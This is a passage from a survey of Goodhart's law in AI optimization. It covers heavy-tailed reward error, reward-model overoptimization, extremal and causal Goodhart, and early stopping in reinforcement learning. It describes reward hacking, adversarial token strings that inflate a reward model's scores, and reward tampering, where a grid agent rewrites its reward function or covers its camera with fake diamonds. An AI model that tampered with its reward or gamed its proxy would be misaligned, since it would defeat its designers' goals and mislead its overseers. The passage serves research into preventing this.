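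A companion theorem shows that the average of a light-tailed quantity can change only a little when the KL divergence is small. If the goal is light-tailed, its average therefore stays about the same even when the proxy reward rises sharply. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, although the result is only that the goal ends up no better than under the original model. The theorem does not require the error to be independent of the goal. It shows only that such policies exist, and whether training finds one depends on the training method.

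With light-tailed error, the penalty can work. The policy that best balances reward and penalty multiplies each option's original probability by e^(M/β), up to a constant. Since M = G + ξ, this factor is e^(G/β) × e^(ξ/β). If G and ξ are independent, e^(ξ/β) has no effect on the distribution of the goal, while e^(G/β) favours high values of G more strongly as β shrinks. Kwa and colleagues conclude that the expected goal then grows without limit if the goal is unbounded. The proof needs e^(M/β) to have a finite average for every β. Exponential tails are light but fail this condition, so the theorem requires tails thinner than any exponential.

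Kwa and colleagues ran two experiments with artificial errors that illustrate the difference. In the first, they drew up to 65,536 options and kept the one with the highest proxy score. The goal had a standard deviation of 2, and most of the error distributions had a standard deviation of 1. With normal error, the chosen option's goal value rose steadily as they drew more options. With log-normal or other moderately heavy-tailed errors, it usually peaked after a hundred to a thousand draws and then declined. In the second experiment, they added a heavy-tailed bonus for the word "the" to a language model's reward and trained the model with a KL penalty. The model first wrote reasonable text that used "the" rather often. Later it wrote little besides "the", and its proxy reward passed a billion.

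Clipping the reward would have prevented this, as Kwa and colleagues acknowledge. But clipping can distort a reward that is meant to be heavy-tailed. For instance, if a trading system were rewarded on clipped profits, an enormous loss would be penalized no more than a loss at the clipping limit.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, suggest replacing the KL penalty with one based on Rényi divergence, which is larger than KL when a few options become vastly more probable. For a range of heavy tails that are still thinner than power laws, they prove that capping the Rényi divergence limits how far the expected proxy reward can rise. This does not guarantee any improvement in the goal.

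### What researchers have measured

Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, a 1.4-billion-parameter model and the 7-billion-parameter Starling 7B-alpha. On 30,000 sequences of random tokens (words or pieces of words), the smaller model's scores looked normally distributed, but it was unclear whether Starling's were. On 16,000 texts from a chat model, Starling's scores looked roughly normal. A search for high-scoring token sequences found none that would make the heavy-tailed construction effective. Using the best sequence 1% of the time would have produced a KL divergence of 13.35 and raised the average reward by only about 0.02.

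These are tails of the proxy, because nobody could observe the error directly. Kwa and colleagues argue that a light-tailed proxy strongly suggests light-tailed error, since heavy tails in the error would show up in the proxy unless heavy tails in the goal cancelled them. But independent light-tailed error would not explain the fall in true reward in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They think the most likely explanation is that error and goal are dependent, though they allow that OpenAI's reward models may have had heavier tails than the open ones.

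Later measurements support dependence as an explanation. Gui and colleagues tested 13 reward models on five kinds of task with checkable answers, using 32 candidate answers per question. In six of the 65 combinations of model and task, all in code generation, the answers in the top eighth by score were correct less often than the average answer. In one of them, which used a Starling 7B reward model, picking the highest-scoring of 32 programs instead of a random one lowered the share of correct programs by 16.5 percentage points. Correctness here is either 0 or 1, so the goal cannot have a heavy tail.

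The spread of the scores' upper tail did not help predict which combinations would benefit from a limit on the number of candidates. It scored 0.355 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A measure based on whether the top-scoring answers were correct scored 0.983, and ordinary ranking accuracy scored 0.972. *Chasing the Tail* (2025) likewise finds that errors among the best answers matter most. A reward model that is wrong about those answers can look acceptable under mild optimization and then fail badly as the KL divergence grows.

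Optimization can also create heavier tails. Zhang and colleagues found that open reward models usually look light-tailed on ordinary prompts, then trained a language model to attack one with token strings that need not make sense. Under a KL penalty, the upper tail of the rewards became clearly heavier than normal, and the score from a second reward model rose and then fell. Under Rényi penalties, the tail was thinner and the second score levelled off. The second model is only another proxy, so this is weaker evidence than Gui and colleagues' checked answers.

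### The limits of reasoning from tails

How heavy the tail of a proxy's error is depends on the reference distribution. Starling's scores looked different on random tokens than on a chat model's text, and they could look different again on the output of a model trained to maximize them. Any finding that a proxy has light-tailed error should therefore be reported with a description of the options the researchers sampled.

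The relevant tail is also rarely known, because measuring M − G requires knowing G. El-Mhamdi and Hoang add that the available sample may be too small or biased, and that it is hard to tell whether the error is independent of the goal. More data helps, but a test with 500 options still can't rule out a problem confined to the top one in 10,000, because picking the best of N options depends almost entirely on roughly the top 1/N of scores. In one of Gui and colleagues' simulations, the error's tail was heavy enough that the goal would eventually fall back to its average, but the goal was still rising at 512 options.

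Many real scores are bounded, and a bounded score cannot literally have a heavy tail. Exam marks stop at 100%, and a language model that reads a limited amount of text has only finitely many possible inputs, so its scores are bounded too. Kwa and colleagues treat an error as effectively heavy-tailed if it reaches large enough values and a heavy-tailed distribution fits it well over its range. *Best-of-Tails* (Hsu, Lei and Chen, 2026) instead calls the tail of a score between 0 and 1 heavy when many answers score close to 1. By their estimate, the tail varies widely among 500 prompts given to the same model, so a single label for a reward model would hide that variation.

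When the score is bounded, the theorems about ever-higher thresholds are at best a guide to the middle range, where selection is strict enough for large errors to matter but many options remain. Under stricter selection, only the few highest-scoring options remain, and the result depends on what they are.

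## Extremal Goodhart: what happens at the limits of the possible

The highest-scoring options can be bad even when no error has a heavy tail. In *Goodhart Taxonomy*, Garrabrant starts with a proxy and a goal that follow a joint normal distribution, so stronger selection always helps, and then removes every option outside a large disc. The disc represents the limits of what is feasible, which need not follow the pattern among ordinary options.

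If a proxy M and a goal G each have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and their correlation is 0.8, then options with a proxy value of m have an average goal value of 0.8m. If only the options in the disc M² + G² ≤ 25 are kept, the goal value of those with a proxy value of m can't exceed √(25 − m²).

| Proxy M | Expected goal without the disc | Highest possible goal in the disc | Expected goal in the disc |
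|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.6 | 4.6 | 1.6 |
| 3 | 2.4 | 4.0 | 2.4 |
| 3.65 | 2.9 | 3.4 | 2.7 |
| 4 | 3.2 | 3.0 | 2.6 |
| 4.5 | 3.6 | 2.2 | 2.0 |
| 4.9 | 3.9 | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| 5 | 4.0 | 0 | 0 |

At a proxy value of 3, the limit is too high to matter. At 4, the limit is lower than the goal value that the correlation predicts. At 5, only one option remains, and its goal value is 0, the average over all options.

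The correlation doesn't reveal this. Restricting the options to the disc removes only about one in 5,000, and the correlation among the rest is still 0.80. Even if the proxy had a correlation of 0.99 with the goal, the option with the highest proxy value would still have a goal value of 0, because its position depends only on the disc's shape.

Getting there by chance takes very strong selection. Drawing a million options at random and keeping the one with the highest proxy value typically gives a proxy value near 4.2, where the expected goal is 2.4, the same as at a proxy value of 3. A proxy value above 4.9 occurs about once in 40 trillion draws. But an optimizer that satisfies the argmax assumption selects 5 directly. Garrabrant therefore recommends stopping short of the extreme, for example with regularization (penalizing extreme solutions) or quantilization (choosing at random among high-scoring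 options instead of taking the top one).

Garrabrant's real-world example is again height in basketball. The tallest person on record, Robert Wadlow, grew to 2.72 metres because of a pituitary disorder and needed leg braces to walk.

### Two ways for a pattern to fail far out

Manheim and Garrabrant divide extremal Goodhart into two cases. In one, which they call model insufficiency, the same relation holds everywhere, but the proxy simplifies it and is accurate only in the ordinary range. Suppose h extra hours of lessons a week produce 2h − 0.1h² units of learning, and no school has tried more than two hours. The line 2h fits these schools well, predicting 4 units at two hours when the true value is 3.6. But at 10 hours it predicts 20 when the true value is 10, and at 20 hours it predicts 40 when the true value is zero. Precise enough data from ordinary schools would reveal the curve, although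 a small bend is easy to miss in noisy data.

The other case is a regime change, where the relation between proxy and goal changes beyond some point. Manheim and Garrabrant write the goal G in terms of the proxy M as G = M + x up to a proxy value a, and G = M + y above it. One of their examples is a wind gauge that reads too low once the wind exceeds the instrument's design limit. Data from below a contain no information about y, however precise they are. This makes a regime change harder to anticipate than model insufficiency, but not always worse. In this formula, if y is less than x, the goal drops once at a and then rises with the proxy again, so an optimizer that can push the proxy far enough beyond a still ends with a higher goal value than it had at a.

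Garrabrant's disc is closer to a change in regime, because ordinary options reveal almost nothing about the edge. But it doesn't explain why real limits would have a harmful shape. There is a more specific account for Markov decision processes.

### Faces and corners in the space of policies

*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues, 2024) treats a policy's visit counts as the coordinates of a point. In a process with finitely many states and actions, the points for all possible policies form a convex polytope, a solid with flat faces and corners, like a polygon but usually in many more dimensions. The faces are flat because the constraints that define the shape are linear, as *The Geometry of Nonlinear Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also shows. One such constraint is that no visit count can be negative. Every corner corresponds to a policy that doesn't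 choose actions at random.

Expected reward is linear in visit counts, a fact the main proof about hackability also uses. Each reward function therefore corresponds to a direction in the space of visit counts, the one in which expected reward rises fastest, and the difference between two reward functions can be measured by the angle between their directions. Before measuring the angle, Karwowski and colleagues remove any part of the reward that no policy can affect, such as a fixed bonus for every action. An angle of zero then means that the two functions rank all policies identically.

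For the watering robot in the greenhouse, the polytope is a triangle. Two corners are the roses policy (2 discounted rose waterings) and the beans policy (1 bean watering). At the third, the robot rolls back and forth and waters nothing. As before, the true reward is 3 for roses and 4 for beans, and the careless designer's proxy counts only beans. The angle between the two rewards is 42°.

The optimization starts from a policy that picks each action half the time and follows steepest ascent, which always changes the visit counts in the direction that raises the proxy reward fastest.

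| Point on the path | Rose waterings | Bean waterings | Proxy reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random policy | 0.75 | 0.25 | 1 | 3.25 |
| Path meets an edge | 0.63 | 0.69 | 2.75 | 4.63 |
| Beans policy | 0 | 1 | 4 | 4 |

On the first leg, the robot mostly cuts out pointless rolling. It gives up only two-sevenths of a rose watering for each additional bean watering, so both rewards rise. At the edge of the triangle, the robot no longer rolls away from the beans, so it can water them more only by leaving the roses sooner. It then gives up two rose waterings for each additional bean watering, gaining 4 from the beans and losing 6 from the roses.

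The turn at the edge does not always make the true reward fall. If watering the roses were worth only 1, each additional bean watering would gain 4 and lose 2, so the true reward would rise all the way to the beans policy. Karwowski and colleagues explain that, in general, the true reward can start to fall at a face only if the angle between the two rewards exceeds the angle between the proxy and the perpendicular to that face. For the robot, these angles are 42° and 29°. If watering the roses were worth 1, the first angle would be only 14°, so the true reward could not fall.

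In a larger polytope, the path meets one face after another and may turn at each. Karwowski and colleagues prove that, under steepest ascent, the proxy gain per unit of distance never increases after a turn. The path therefore points less and less in the proxy's direction, which makes later segments riskier for the true reward.

### What the geometry settles and what depends on the path

The polytope, the linear rewards, and the corner that maximizes the proxy do not depend on how the robot learns. Any method that finds the best policy for the careless designer's proxy ends up at the beans, with a true reward of 4 when 6 was available.

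The rise and fall in true reward does depend on the method. If the robot's visit counts moved in a straight line from the random policy to the beans policy, its true reward would start and end at the same values as before but climb steadily, from 3.25 to 4, because a linear function cannot change direction on a straight line. Karwowski and colleagues expect most methods of policy optimization to roughly follow steepest ascent, because it resembles gradient-based training. A commenter on *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, the blog post that introduces their paper, thinks the reinforcement learning of language models is "probably extremely dissimilar" from this process. Nobody in the discussion offers evidence that settles the point, so the explanation is best supported for small problems where one can compute the path.

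Whether optimizing a proxy does harm also depends on the starting point. In *Against Proxy Optimization*, Neth considers someone who values happiness x and beauty y equally but maximizes only happiness, subject to 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20 with x and y nonnegative. This person ends at x ≈ 4.25 and y = 0, for a total value of 4.25. That is a serious loss from a start at (3, 3), where the total is 6, but a small gain from a start at (2, 2), where the total is 4. True value can therefore fall from its peak and still end higher than if the person had done nothing. Similarly, the robot's true reward falls from 4.63 to 4 but stays above that of the random policy.

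*Constructing Goodhart* argues that real organizations usually start near the boundary. People tend to agree quickly on changes that improve one aspect of a factory's output without harming another, so the remaining changes are trade-offs. Improving one measure then harms something else from the start. This need not reduce overall value at first, since the factory may have started with too much of whatever is reduced.

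### How often the true reward falls

To see how common drops are, Karwowski and colleagues generated many small artificial environments, including grids of up to 14 by 14 squares, grids with a cliff the agent could slip off, branching trees, and processes of up to 512 states with random transitions. For each environment, they drew two reward functions at random, took one as the true reward, and blended the two in different proportions to get ten proxies at increasing distances from the true reward.

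They then used two methods to compute policies at 27 levels of optimization pressure. One adds a bonus for random behaviour and shrinks it as the pressure rises. The other picks each action with a probability that depends on how good the action would be under the best policy, and favours better actions more strongly as the pressure rises. Both methods give nearly random policies at low pressure and policies that are nearly optimal for the proxy at high pressure. They measured the drop as the highest true reward at any pressure minus the true reward at full pressure, on a scale where the worst policy scores 0 and the best scores 1.

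The true reward dropped in 19.3% of 30,400 data points. In the rest, optimizing an imperfect proxy further never reduced the true reward, although the true reward may have stayed well below its maximum. The two optimization methods gave similar results.

The 19.3% figure shows that drops can occur without heavy-tailed noise, a hostile agent or a specially constructed example. It is not a rate for real systems, because it depends on which environments the experimenters included and how far apart they placed the rewards. It also counts every drop, however small, and comes from proxies made by blending in random numbers, which is not how real designers choose them.

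In follow-up experiments, Karwowski and colleagues varied one feature at a time, mostly in the environments with random transitions. The angle between the rewards had the clearest effect. Its correlation with the size of the drop was 0.29, which accounts for about 8% of the variation. More distant proxies also tended to peak at lower pressure. Agents that gave more weight to later rewards had slightly larger drops, with a correlation of 0.07. The number of states had no detectable effect. More actions went with very slightly smaller drops, with a correlation of only −0.06, though Karwowski and colleagues call this effect surprisingly significant. Most of the fitted lines imply an average drop of roughly 1% to 3% of the full range, including cases with no drop.

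### Stopping before the fall

A designer who sees only the proxy reward cannot tell whether the true reward has begun to fall, but one who also knows that the angle between the two rewards is at most θ can tell when a fall becomes possible. Let α be the angle between the optimizer's current direction and the proxy's direction. As long as α + θ is below 90°, the current step increases the reward under every function that could be the true one. Once the sum exceeds 90°, the step decreases the reward under at least one of them.

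Karwowski and colleagues turn this into a test that uses only the proxy and the visit counts. For a step from policy π to policy π′, the optimizer should stop if

$$\frac{J_M(\pi')-J_M(\pi)}{\lVert F^{\pi'}-F^{\pi}\rVert}<\sin(\theta)\,\lVert R_M\rVert$$

The left side is the gain in expected proxy reward per unit of distance moved. The last factor on the right is the length of the proxy's reward vector after removing the part that no policy can affect. This length is also the largest possible gain per unit of distance, so the test is whether the gain has fallen below sin θ times its maximum.

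For the robot, the slope is 3.35 on the first leg and 1.63 along the edge. With θ = 42°, the threshold is 2.26, so the rule stops the robot at the edge, where its true reward is 4.63 rather than the 4 it would get by continuing to the beans. If the designer had wrongly believed the angle was at most 25°, the threshold would have been 1.41, and the robot would have gone on to the beans. If roses are really worth only 1 and the designer still uses the cautious bound of 42°, the robot stops at the edge with a true reward of 3.38, although it could have reached 4 by continuing. Stopping at the edge therefore gains 0.63 with the original value of roses but loses 0.63 when they are worth 1, and the designer cannot tell from the proxy reward which case applies.

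If the bound on the angle is correct, every step that passes the test improves the true reward, whether or not the path follows steepest ascent. The path does matter for a further claim, that the rule stops at the point on the path with the highest worst-case true reward. This claim holds only if the slope keeps decreasing, as it does under steepest ascent. With other methods, the rule may stop too early.

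In the experiments, the rule prevented every drop. The experimenters could calculate the exact angle because they knew the true reward, which a designer would not. Even with this advantage, stopping early reduced the true reward by an average of about 10% in the random environments, 20% in the trees, 30% in the ordinary grids and 44% in the cliff grids. The losses varied widely. In the random environments, half of the runs lost about 0.1% or less, while some lost nearly everything. In other runs, stopping early increased the true reward.

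Karwowski and colleagues found that, among runs where unrestricted optimization would have caused a drop, early stopping helped more when the drop was larger. By their fitted line, stopping gives a net benefit only when the drop exceeds about 21% of the full range, which is far above the typical drop, although individual runs vary widely around the line. They recommend early stopping mainly when avoiding a drop matters more than good performance.

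A designer can give up less by searching all policies for the one with the best worst-case true reward, instead of stopping on a fixed path. Karwowski and colleagues show that this amounts to maximizing the proxy reward minus a penalty for visit counts that point away from the proxy's direction. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) develops a related method that estimates the visit counts, computes the worst-case reward for them, and trains the policy against it.

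A designer who can sometimes evaluate the true reward can instead do so whenever the stopping rule is triggered, then improve the proxy and continue. Karwowski and colleagues prove that this reaches the best policy if each evaluation gives a valid bound and the angle eventually shrinks to zero. Neth considers a looser approach, stopping once things are visibly getting worse. This doesn't use the angle, but people must notice the decline and still be able to stop the system.

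### Where a bound on the angle could come from

John Wentworth objects, in a comment on *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, that Goodhart's law is about generalization, not approximation. If a proxy is within ε of the goal for every option, then maximizing it costs at most 2ε. To see this, let c be the option with the highest proxy value and b the one with the highest goal:

$$G_c\;\ge\;M_c-\varepsilon\;\ge\;M_b-\varepsilon\;\ge\;G_b-2\varepsilon$$

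Serious failures therefore occur only when the proxy is badly wrong somewhere. Wentworth's examples are a bounty on dead snakes that led people to farm snakes, and Soviet factories that met a target for the number of nails by making tiny, useless ones. In both, the proxy stopped being even roughly right once people changed their behaviour. A rule that assumes a bound on the angle seems to exclude such cases by assumption.

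One of the paper's authors largely accepts the point in reply. The angle gives equal weight to every action in every state, including those that current policies rarely reach, so two rewards can look close on observed behaviour and still be far apart in angle. In the snake example, the bounty and the true goal would agree well on data from before the farms, but a correct bound would have to cover the farms too. The author sees the results mainly as a step towards training methods that keep re-estimating the angle, and says many of the necessary numbers are hard to approximate.

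Another commenter worries that the rule would stop too soon to be useful. An agent that earns points for moving right in a Mario game also becomes more likely to fall into a pit at first, so a reward for falling into pits might count as a possible true reward. Training would then have to stop before the agent learned to jump over the first pit. According to a reply, a small enough θ excludes such a reward, but none of the existing ideas for finding θ is convincing yet. Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating it from the amount of training data behind a learned reward, or from expert judgements of the true reward. If those data come only from ordinary behaviour, the estimate can miss a change in regime.

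## Causal Goodhart: acting on the measure instead of its causes

A high proxy value is evidence about the goal only if it arose in the usual way. An education authority that searches for schools with high marks will mostly find schools that teach well. An official who alters a school's marks can raise them just as high, but the pupils will have learned no more than before.

### Observing a high score and setting one

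Let C be the quality of a school's teaching. It affects both marks and learning, and each of these also depends on something else:

$$M=C+e_1,\qquad G=C+e_2$$

For example, e₁ could be luck in the exam and e₂ the help that pupils get at home. C, e₁ and e₂ are independent standard normal variables. Marks have no effect on learning in this model, and the two have a correlation of 0.5 only because they share the cause C.

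Suppose the authority observes a school with M = 2. Teaching and luck vary equally, so by the shrinkage formula the expected value of C is 1. Help at home is unrelated to marks, so its expected value stays at 0. The expected goal is therefore 1.

Now suppose an official sets M to 2 by force. To find the effect, replace the equation for M with M = 2 and leave the other equation alone. The goal is still C + e₂, which averages 0. The do-notation of the computer scientist Judea Pearl distinguishes the two cases:

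$$E[G\mid M=2]=1,\qquad E[G\mid do(M=2)]=0$$

The expression do(M = 2) means that someone has set the marks, M, to 2, regardless of their usual causes. This does not improve learning, even if M is set to 200. Better teaching does, because do(C = 2) raises the expected values of both marks and learning to 2.

A theorem that models optimization as conditioning on a high proxy value cannot capture this problem. Under Majka and El-Mhamdi's formula for jointly normal variables, expected learning rises by half a unit for each unit increase in the threshold, so selecting on marks looks harmless however high the threshold is.

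Garrabrant's *Goodhart Taxonomy* tests for causal Goodhart by asking whether the failure disappears when one samples a world with a high proxy value instead of causing the high value. For example, someone who wants to be taller might notice that height correlates with basketball skill and take up basketball. A randomly chosen skilled player will tend to be tall, but practicing basketball doesn't increase height.

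Sampling is safe only if few of the high scores come from interference. Suppose one school in 1,000 secretly adds 6 to its marks. Among schools that score 2, almost none have cheated, and expected learning is still 1. Among schools that score 6, about 89% have cheated, and expected learning is 0.33, compared with 3 if no school cheated. The authority only selected schools by score, so from its side this is extremal Goodhart, even though the schools' intervention caused it.

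### Three places to intervene

Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish three kinds of causal Goodhart by what the regulator, their term for whoever uses the proxy, acts on.

The regulator may act on a shared cause, as with do(C = 2). Learning improves, but marks no longer correlate with learning across schools, because the remaining differences come only from e₁ and e₂. Choosing among these schools by their marks would therefore not favour those with more learning.

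The regulator may also act on an intermediary between the goal and the proxy. For example, learning affects pupils' answers, which determine their marks. If a teacher dictates the answers, marks rise and no longer depend on learning. The regulator may also manipulate the metric directly, as when a teacher changes the marks. If the teacher changes only some of them, the marks still partly reflect learning.

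This can happen even to someone who understands the causes. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of a regulator who uses wind speeds to decide where to build windmills. Enough windmills in one area will slow the wind there, so the old measurements no longer apply, even if the regulator knew this would happen.

Conversely, a mistake about causes does not produce causal Goodhart unless someone acts on it. An authority that wrongly believed marks cause learning, but used them only to choose schools, would still get an expected goal value of 1 from a school that scored 2. Manheim and Garrabrant classify the harm from such mistakes as regressional or extremal, as does the post *Non-Adversarial Goodhart and AI Risks*.

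This makes an example in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* harder to classify. Informative answers may tend to be both long and good, so a learned reward may give longer answers higher scores. Picking the longest of several ordinary answers would still tend to give an informative one. By Garrabrant's test, the failure is causal only if training teaches the language model to pad its answers.

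### Tampering with the reward

An agent trained by reward can sometimes act on the process that produces the reward. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) analyzes this with causal influence diagrams, where squares stand for the agent's decisions, diamonds for its rewards, circles for everything else, and arrows for causal influence. The proxy is the reward the agent observes, and the goal is the reward the designer intended.

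Everitt and colleagues call an event an instrumental goal if the agent can cause it and it increases the observed reward. In a causal diagram, this requires a path of arrows from an action, through the thing affected, to a reward. The designer wants the agent to use the path that runs through the state of the world. If another path runs through the reward function, the agent may be able to get more reward by tampering with that function. A diagram can rule out an instrumental goal but cannot prove that one exists, because an arrow only shows that an influence is possible.

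Their main example is a grid in which an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The designer wants the agent to earn 1 for each diamond and −1 for each rock. The reward function starts out reversed, but visiting a user corrects it. Certain tiles also let the agent switch the reward for rocks or diamonds between −1 and 1. A standard agent that plays optimally sets both rewards to 1 and pushes everything into the goal area. With one diamond and one rock there, it observes a reward of 2, while the intended reward is 0. With only the diamond there, the observed and intended rewards would both be 1.

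An agent can also leave the reward function intact and falsify its input. In another version of the grid, the agent covers its own camera view with fake diamonds. Everitt and colleagues distinguish tampering from exploiting a badly specified reward. The watering robot that ignores the roses isn't tampering, because it follows the reward function as the careless designer wrote it.

One remedy is to have the agent evaluate every plan with its current reward function, so that it gains nothing by changing the function later. The result depends on how the agent plans. If it foresees that a new reward function would change its later actions, it has a reason to protect the current one, so in the grid it avoids the user and gathers rocks. If it plans as though the current function will determine all its later actions, it has no reason to avoid the user or touch the tiles, and it gathers diamonds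 as intended.

The proof that this second agent won't tamper assumes that the reward function affects the world only through the agent's actions, and that the rewards depend only on the state of the world. The first assumption would fail if, for instance, the agent could win other agents' cooperation by showing them a friendlier reward function.

Everitt and colleagues make no detailed assumption about which type of agent can tamper, and they say their remedies remain valid however capable the agent becomes. But the learning method may influence which of the two planners a designer gets. They cite analyses suggesting that some variants of SARSA may naturally produce the planner that protects its reward function, while Q-learning may naturally produce the one that doesn't. SARSA learns from the actions the agent actually takes, and Q-learning learns from the best available action.

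### A recommender that changes its users

El-Mhamdi and Hoang simulate an algorithm that recommends items to a user whose taste shifts towards whatever it recommends. Each item is a number x, and the user's own taste is θ = 0.2. After t recommendations, the user's current preference is

$$\theta_t=\frac{\alpha\theta+\sum_{j=1}^{t}x_j}{\alpha+t}$$

α is the number of recommendations needed to outweigh the user's own taste. After each item, the user asks for a higher or lower one, and the algorithm moves by ω/t in that direction. Satisfaction is the sum over 100 rounds of 1/(0.00001 + d²), where d is the gap between the item and the user's current preference. The candidate algorithms differ only in ω.

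The designers assume α = 50 in their measure, but the real value is 5. They therefore expect the user's own taste to keep a third of its weight after 100 recommendations, when it actually keeps about 5%. Across 100,000 random values of ω, the measure and the goal had a correlation of 0.8. El-Mhamdi and Hoang report that the best algorithm, with ω = 0.31, reached a goal value of 56,539. The algorithm with the highest measure, 61,099, had ω = 0.19 and a goal value of only 986.

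These figures don't seem to follow from the printed equations. If the first item is 0, an algorithm with ω = 0.19 recommends 0, 0.19, 0.095 and then 0.158. The real preference is 0.160 by then, and this close match alone should add about 70,000, which is more than the best total reported. The paper also gives the same value for the goal and the measure at ω = 0.31. El-Mhamdi and Hoang do not regard the simulation as compelling evidence.

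Their general argument doesn't depend on the simulation. Developers usually test an algorithm on fixed data, but deploying it changes the people who supply the data. The measure is the algorithm's performance on the old data, and the goal is its performance on the data that results from deploying it.

This also limits an example of safety in Garrabrant's *Goodhart Taxonomy*, which describes choosing an algorithm by its results on test inputs as free of causal Goodhart because the choice doesn't affect how the algorithm performs. That holds if the later inputs are random. But a recommender influences its later inputs, so designers who only select among algorithms can still end up with one that intervenes.

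### When other people respond

In 1902, French officials in Hanoi paid a bounty for dead rats, and later for rat tails alone. John, Caldwell and colleagues (2024) recount in *Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails* that residents delivered thousands of tails, tailless rats began to appear around the city, and some people bred rats for the bounty. When the scheme ended, the breeders released their rats and the population surged.

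This is adversarial Goodhart, and because the officials' own incentive prompted the response, Manheim and Garrabrant would call it a cobra effect. An agent can also exploit a regulator's choice without any bounty. Suppose a publisher lists lesson plans, and a head teacher picks the one with the highest expected marks. For each possible plan, the publisher measures how far book sales and the part of the marks that reflects no learning are from their averages, and lists the plans for which the product of these two differences is high. Each listed plan is therefore either above average on both or below average on both. By choosing on marks, the head teacher rejects the plans that are below average on both and picks one that sells many books. This can happen even if sales and marks are unrelated among all possible plans.

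In 1976, Robert Lucas described a similar problem in economics, now called the Lucas critique. Relations estimated under one policy may not hold under another, because people adapt to the new policy. Hennessy and Goodhart apply this idea to predictive models in *Goodhart's Law and Machine Learning* (2023).

In Hennessy and Goodhart's model, a statistician fits a formula to unmanipulated data and publishes it, and people then falsify their data to get more favorable predictions. Suppose a lender's formula adds 2 points for each unit of a characteristic x, and faking a units takes effort equivalent to a²/2 points. The applicant's net gain, 2a − a²/2, is greatest at a = 2, so every applicant gains 4 points through effort worth 2. The lender can restore accuracy by subtracting 4 points from everyone, but the faking continues, because an applicant who stopped would lose 4 points and save only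 effort worth 2. Hennessy and Goodhart describe this as an inefficient equilibrium in which people continue a wasteful and futile manipulation.

The right correction depends on the cost of faking. In a company's accounts, the cost may depend on how large the fake is relative to the true figure. If the cost is a²/2x, applicants with a higher x fake more, and the lender has to reduce the weight on x instead. With a weight of 1, each applicant reports twice the true x, and the score is 2x, as it was with honest data.

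Hennessy and Goodhart's general method is to take each candidate formula, work out how people would respond to it, add that response to the honest data, and choose the formula that then fits best. The statistician must know the costs, and the method is harder to apply if they differ between people. In the first example, an applicant whose costs were four times as high would gain 1 point instead of 4. Two equally reliable borrowers with these different costs would then be 3 points apart, and subtracting the same amount from both would not close that gap.

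*Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (2020) takes a related approach but estimates its model of manipulation from data, and its method is meant to work even when everyone knows the decision rule. In *Goodhart Taxonomy*, Garrabrant instead suggests keeping the proxy secret, though this probably wouldn't work against a superintelligent adversary.

### How general the problem is

John and colleagues argue that examples from many fields, including the Hanoi rats, share one mechanism, which they call proxy failure. When a regulator rewards or selects agents by a proxy, this creates pressure for the proxy to diverge from the goal. They argue that this requires feedback that has consequences for the agents, and a system complex enough that many causal paths lead to the proxy partly independently of the goal. For example, if an hour of teaching raises marks and learning by 1 each, while an hour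 of drill raises marks by 2 but doesn't improve learning, rewarding marks favours drill.

This can happen without anyone intending it. John and colleagues extend the account to addiction, in which drugs raise the dopamine signals that the brain uses as a proxy for value. The "agents" in this case are neural representations of actions, which cannot scheme. The actor does need the power to change something that affects the proxy more favourably than the goal, and there must be a process that favours such changes, such as learning, natural selection or deliberate planning. *Causal Campbell-Goodhart's Law and Reinforcement Learning* (Ashton, 2021) studies the causal error in a problem simple enough to solve analytically or by learning methods without neural networks.

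John and colleagues call proxy failure "an inherent risk", which is a weaker claim than a theorem. They say that pressure does not guarantee failure, because a proxy with a direct causal link to the goal may remain reliable, and competition may force a regulator to correct a bad proxy. They have no formal model of the common mechanism, and their hypothesis that complexity makes failure more likely still needs rigorous testing.

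Several of the 20 commentaries published alongside the article questioned how it assigns goals. John and colleagues treat a peacock's tail as a proxy for the quality of his offspring, and say that showy but unfit males can exploit this proxy. Nonacs objected that a peahen's true goal is successful offspring, and that sons who inherit an attractive tail are successful, so the proxy hasn't failed. Bartlett thought the article relied too little on human-like notions of purpose. Pernu thought it relied on them too much, and pointed out that addiction is a success from the dopamine system's perspective.

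In their response, John and colleagues accept that proxy failure exists only relative to a chosen regulator, goal and agent, and deny that any one choice is correct. That answers Nonacs and Pernu, but it also means that causal structure alone cannot establish a failure. In the common-cause model, for example, forcing M up does nothing for someone who wants learning, but it fully achieves the goal of someone who is paid according to the mark.

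## Selection and control: which failures need an optimizer that intervenes

*Selection vs Control* (Demski, 2019) roughly distinguishes optimization that chooses among options without changing them from optimization that changes them, and argues that people make mistakes by treating the two as one. For example, an education authority that picks the school with the highest marks is selecting, while an official who alters a school's marks is exercising control.

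A selection process tries candidates and keeps the best. Demski's standard example is simulated annealing, a search method that repeatedly proposes a candidate and measures how good it is. A candidate might be a set of weights for a neural network. The search can try any candidate at any time and gets direct feedback on each. No trial affects how good the other candidates are, and only the final output counts. The simplest selection process is a filter that goes through a list once and rejects some entries.

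A control process gets only one run. A heat-seeking missile, for example, uses its sensors to steer along a single path, and each turn changes what it can still reach. Full feedback comes too late to use. Finding the same target by selection would require something like the device imagined in *Control vs Selection*, which can teleport its user to any point in space and back.

A selector's performance is easier to measure than a controller's, because we can compare its output with a randomly chosen candidate. Yudkowsky's measure of optimization power suits selectors, since it is based on how small a share of the possible outcomes are at least as good as the one achieved. To measure a controller's performance, we first have to decide what else could have happened and what an unoptimized run would look like.

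### Mixed and unclear cases

Demski describes a range of systems that do a job without obviously searching. A bottle cap has no meaningful sensors or actuators. A thermostat senses the temperature and corrects it. A plant resembles a very complicated thermostat, and a guided missile may use a simple model of the world to track its target but steer by fixed formulas. A chess program is also a controller, since it can't take back a move, but it chooses each move by searching through many possible ones. According to Demski, the best way known to build a very powerful controller is to put a search inside it.

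Selection can also produce controllers, as when engineers train a robot's neural network in a physics simulation. A clever search is itself partly a controller, because it must use its limited computing time well and can't recover time it has already used.

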